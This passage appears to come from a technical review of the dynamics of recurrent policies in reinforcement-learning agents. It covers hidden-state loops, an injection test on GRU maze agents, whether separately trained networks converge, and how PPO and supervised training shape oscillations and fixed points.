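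Averaging the hidden state also removes all information about how the state moves. Two loops with the same centre could run in opposite directions or recover from disturbances at different rates.

The *injection test* gives stronger evidence that the hidden state matters for behaviour. A GRU agent in a new maze typically needed about 250 steps to find an efficient route and settle on it. When the researchers started it with a hidden state from its own settled loop in that maze, it typically needed only about 50. The time stayed at about 50 steps when they kept only the hidden-state directions most correlated with behaviour and randomised the rest, but returned to about 250 when they randomised just those directions.

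So the agent stores its route in those directions and uses it. The test does not show that the agent needs a cycle to store the route, because the researchers inserted a single state at the start of an episode, and a memory held at a fixed point could have the same effect.

### Are separately trained agents alike?

The correlations and the injection test both relate an agent's loops to that same agent's behaviour. Li and colleagues do not report a distance between the dynamics of separately trained agents in the main text or the appendices. The "seeds" in their plots are the numbers used to generate the levels, not the networks' starting weights.

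Their closest evidence on this question is a set of plots of different architectures playing the same level. They describe the loops as "notably similar" and suggest that the coarse shape is largely independent of architecture. They give no measurements to support this, and the loops could be similar because agents that take similar routes through the same level receive similar observations. The suggestion also seems to conflict with the finding of Maheswaranathan and colleagues that geometry is the property that varies most with architecture.

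Li and colleagues argue that any agent that solves a task has to deal with the same set of possible behaviours, and that its hidden states mirror the relations between those behaviours, so different agents' hidden states should end up with similar geometry. They suggest this could also explain the similarity that Safaie and colleagues found between animals.

The argument has a gap, because two things can each correlate with a third and only weakly with each other. For each setting, the researchers calculated how well the distances between an agent's loops matched the distances between its routes. On Jumper, the correlation was 0.85 for Mamba and 0.75 for the GRU. If two sets of distances have correlations of r₁ and r₂ with a third set, their correlation with each other must lie between

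r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) and r₁r₂ + √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

Even if both agents had taken identical routes, the correlation between their loops could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.99. The researchers have the hidden states needed to calculate the correlation directly.

Li and colleagues also restrict their claim to tasks with episodes and leave continuous control without resets to future work. A walking robot's situation repeats with every stride, so the forcing argument could carry over to its sensor readings. But the repetition would have to come from the ground and the robot's own legs, and any slip or shove would disturb it.

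### Rewards and correct answers

The training method may have a larger effect on how a network behaves under constant input. It affected the networks' internal dynamics in a 2015 experiment on monkeys' muscle activity and in the 2024 study of simulated arms by Codol and colleagues. Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025) examined the attractors directly in *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*.

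The researchers trained vanilla RNNs with 250 ReLU units to judge which way a noisy signal pointed, sometimes with a second signal to ignore. Some networks learned from reward, using PPO, and others learned from the correct output at every step, using supervised learning. Training stopped when a network reached 95 per cent accuracy. They then held the signal constant for much longer than in a normal trial and recorded where the hidden state settled.

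The supervised networks almost always settled at a fixed point. The reinforcement-trained networks also used two stable fixed points to hold the final decision, but many kept oscillating while the signal was present, most often when the evidence was weak. Kononov and colleagues call these oscillations *quasi-periodic*. In a network that updates in steps, an oscillation's period need not be a whole number of steps, so the state can travel forever around a closed curve, the discrete-time counterpart of a limit cycle, without landing on exactly the same point twice.

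The initial weights, drawn at random from between −δ and δ, also mattered. A larger δ made oscillations much more common after reinforcement learning but had little effect after supervised learning. In a 250×250 matrix of such weights, the largest eigenvalues have a magnitude of about 9δ, so with a large enough δ, the network starts with directions in which activity rotates and grows. The oscillations may be partly left over from initialization, with supervised training removing them and PPO leaving them in place. The degeneracy study by Huang, Singh and colleagues supports this possibility, since their networks differed more when training changed the initial features less.

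Kononov and colleagues prefer another explanation, that exploration discovers oscillations because they help the network weigh ambiguous evidence. They found that oscillations correlated with better performance, but acknowledge that they have not tested whether the networks need them. One test could be to suppress the oscillation during a trial and check whether accuracy falls. A normal trial might also end before the oscillation develops, in which case the network would have the attractor without using it.

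The two groups of networks differed in more than exploration. The supervised networks were trained to output "keep waiting" at every step before the decision, which could suppress fluctuations that a reward would not penalize. The study also covers only one family of tasks, one architecture and one algorithm of each kind, so it does not establish a general rule about reinforcement learning.

Learning also depends on whether the network controls its own inputs during training. Ger and Barak found that two otherwise identical linear networks learn in markedly different ways if one trains in a closed loop and the other on fixed inputs. The two networks could still arrive at similar dynamics, but this difference in learning is a reason for caution when applying results from disembodied supervised networks to robots.

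### What the task settles and what it leaves open

No experiment has varied the task, architecture and training method independently while measuring the same properties of the dynamics each time. The table gives the most likely source of each property on present evidence.

| Property | Where it holds | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden state repeats when the observations repeat | All architectures and training methods that Li and colleagues plotted | The task, together with contraction |
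| A repelling fixed point lies inside the loop for a sine wave | Every architecture that learned the task | The task |
| Memories sit at fixed points or slow points | Ordinary networks, but not penalised ones | The bias of ordinary training |
| Many directions share a running total | Gated networks, but not vanilla RNNs | The architecture |
| The network oscillates while weighing evidence | More often after PPO than after supervised learning | The training method and initial weights |

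The task determines the coarse properties of the dynamics, which leave the most room for different mechanisms. A walking policy's hidden state will almost certainly loop, whether the policy is a GRU or a Mamba network and however it was trained, but the source of the rhythm can depend on the architecture. A standard Mamba policy has to get its rhythm from the body, a clock or some other changing input, such as its own previous actions. A GRU policy with the same gait could contain an oscillator. If the GRU's hidden state also settled to a fixed point under every constant input taken from its gait, the two policies would share a property that the GRU's architecture does not guarantee.
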